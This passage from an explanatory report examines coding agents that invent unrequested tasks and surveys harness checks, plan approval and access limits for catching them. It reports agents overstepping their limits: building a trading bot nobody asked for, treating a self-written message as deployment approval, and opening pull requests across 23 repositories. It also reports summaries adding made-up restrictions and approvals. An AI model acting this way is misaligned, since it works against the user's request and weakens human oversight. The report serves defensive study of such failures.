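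Even with the full version of CLARITI, only about 37% of the questions were about missing information that the complete report contained. Real users would have had to read and dismiss the rest. In an earlier comparison, asking more questions didn't reliably lead to more fixes, and users could answer a smaller share of them. The simulated user also always replied and had the complete report, so the experiment didn't measure annoyance or waiting time.

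Together with the training experiment by Trinh and colleagues, this is good evidence that developers can train models to ask better questions about a real task. It is weaker evidence about prompts that say only "continue", because every report still described a bug.

Ji and colleagues tested no mitigations in UnderspecBench. They propose rewarding models for asking when the target or scope is unclear, giving every agent a prominent tool for asking the user questions, and having the operating system block destructive commands. The first two could reduce invented tasks, but the third would only limit the damage they cause.

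An agent can also state its reading of the request before it writes any files, which is quicker than asking a question but helps only if someone is there to read it. A line such as "I'll build a viewer for Strava activities" would have let the AI Studio user object within seconds. When the reading is obvious, the agent doesn't need to wait for a reply.

### Comparing the plan with the request

If an agent abandons a request that is still in its context, the harness can remind it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) gives the example of an agent that stops running tests after about 20 tool calls, although the instruction to run them is still in its system prompt. The paper's harness adds a short reminder when any of eight events occurs, such as the agent trying to finish with items left on the to-do list. Switching to another project isn't one of these events, but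 a harness could detect a switch by comparing the agent's plan with the user's stored request.

Suppose a user asks for an animation engine in a Flutter project, with the new files in lib/motion_cursor, but the agent plans to create broker.py, risk.py and dip_scanner.py, as in the trading-bot case. The table also includes a less obvious mistake, where the agent plans a Flutter to-do list app and puts it in the right folder.

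| Check | Python trading bot | Flutter to-do app |
|---|---|---|
| Is the user's request in the model's input? | Catches it only if the request is missing or damaged | Catches it only if the request is missing or damaged |
| Do the file types and folders fit the request? | Catches it | Misses it |
| Does the purpose of the plan fit the request? | Catches it | Catches it |
| Did the user send the message that the agent is obeying? | Catches it only if the agent made up a message | Catches it only if the agent made up a message |
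| May the agent write in this folder? | Misses it | Misses it |

The second check needs no language model, since a Flutter project is written in Dart and a short script can flag three Python files. The third needs a person or another model to read the plan. A to-do list clearly isn't an animation engine, but a demonstration screen full of animations would be harder to judge.

Whoever checks the plan has to compare it with the user's own words. If the harness compares it with the summary instead, a plan for a Flask app will match a false summary about a Flask app, and the check will miss the error. The check also has to run again during the work, because canardleteer's agent edited the right Rust files before it switched to the blind-box shop.

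The main drawback is false alarms. Flutter projects can legitimately contain Python scripts, such as ones that prepare images. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that invented tasks occur in 1 in 10,000 sessions, and the check flags 90% of them and 1% of ordinary sessions. In a million sessions it would catch 90 invented tasks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so users would nearly always be right to dismiss an alarm. The harness could avoid most of these interruptions by first showing the agent the original request again and alerting the user only if the plan still doesn't fit it.

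Some products already ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists the coding agent Devin among them. This approach seems well suited to catching invented tasks, because the user can see the purpose of the work in a plan but usually not in a single command. It is still unclear how many invented tasks it would catch.

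### Accepting instructions only from the user

A harness can prevent an invented user message from counting as permission. When an agent asks whether to deploy something, the harness can hold the deployment until it records a real keypress or click, so the deployment won't go ahead if the model writes "Please deploy" itself. This works only for actions that the harness holds back, and Dwyer had switched off the approval prompts. It also wouldn't stop an agent from writing code in response to its own suggestion.

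Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, turns this idea into rules that a developer can test. Messages typed by a person should be labeled as such, and the harness should treat the model's output as a request, not a decision, and text from web pages and other agents as data. The rules come mainly from Joshi's experience of building a harness called Crewroom. Crewroom meets 11 of the 30 items on Joshi's checklist and fails 14, including the one on marking outside text as data. Joshi didn't test the other 5. The paper is a design guide and doesn't measure how many mistakes the rules prevent.

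Summaries can also contain approvals that nobody gave. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) found them in 0.1% of the summaries by one small open model and 1.3% of those by another. In one case, a summary reported a colleague's approval of a change but left out that the colleague had withdrawn it. Chu replaced such sentences with neutral filler and ran the agents again from the same point. Runs with unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 of 120, though Chu pooled those runs after seeing the results. In a later set of 48 runs, the number fell from 17 to 11, a drop too small to rule out chance.

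Writing the true permissions into summaries with made-up restrictions raised the number of successful runs from 32 to 102 of 148, but runs that broke a rule rose from 8 to 16. Changing the system prompt worked better. When Chu replaced the vague sentence "Some actions need approval" with one saying that only the rules or the user's request can require approval, made-up restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries on new tasks. The agents asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before. Chu specified this test in advance, so it is the most reliable of these results, but it covers made-up restrictions and not made-up projects.

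### Advice that nobody has measured

Vendors often tell users to start a new chat. IBM's *Context poisoning*, a help page for its coding assistant Bob, warns that a corrective message may help for only one or two exchanges, because the wrong text stays in the conversation. IBM gives no figures, but its explanation fits how a harness works. But a new chat can't repair the harness. One Cursor user found a false summary at the start of a new chat.

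Cursor's staff have also recommended choosing another model, again without publishing any rates.

Naming the exact file or object has much better support, because Ji and colleagues varied whether the target had a unique name and found far fewer mistakes when it did. Their experiment covered wrong targets, so it doesn't show that naming files would stop an agent from inventing a project. In the trading-bot case, the agent wrote its bot even though the developer had named a folder.

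The guide *Brief a subagent like a stranger* recommends telling a subagent the goal, the relevant files, the constraints and the form of the answer. It warns that a subagent told only to fix "the login bug" will pick a plausible bug. This is sensible advice from practice, but Kolev's case shows that a long brief can also pass on the main agent's guesses. Quoting the user's message separately would let the subagent distinguish the user's request from those guesses.

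### Limiting the damage

Version control, restricted file access and approval prompts still help when every other check fails, but they don't make an agent less likely to invent a task. With version control, the developer in the trading-bot case could have listed the new files and removed them in a minute or two. Saving a version just before the agent starts makes this safer by keeping the user's earlier changes separate from the agent's. Version control can't take back a published article or a message that someone has already read.

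Restricted file access limits how far a mistake can spread. In Pana's case, an agent with access to one repository couldn't have opened pull requests in 23. The restriction doesn't prevent an unwanted project inside the permitted folder, which is where the trading bot was. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They conclude that tools should distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

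Approval prompts could stop an invented task if users read them carefully and the prompts showed what the agent was trying to achieve, but most show a single line with the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

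More approval prompts can make this worse, because people stop reading them. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. A human had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue, so a tool shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

Rejecting an action has a similar weakness. A user who refuses to let the agent create broker.py has rejected only that file, and the agent may go on to create risk.py. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. For an invented project, that option would be most useful on the first permission prompt, with the user's original request shown beside the agent's plan.
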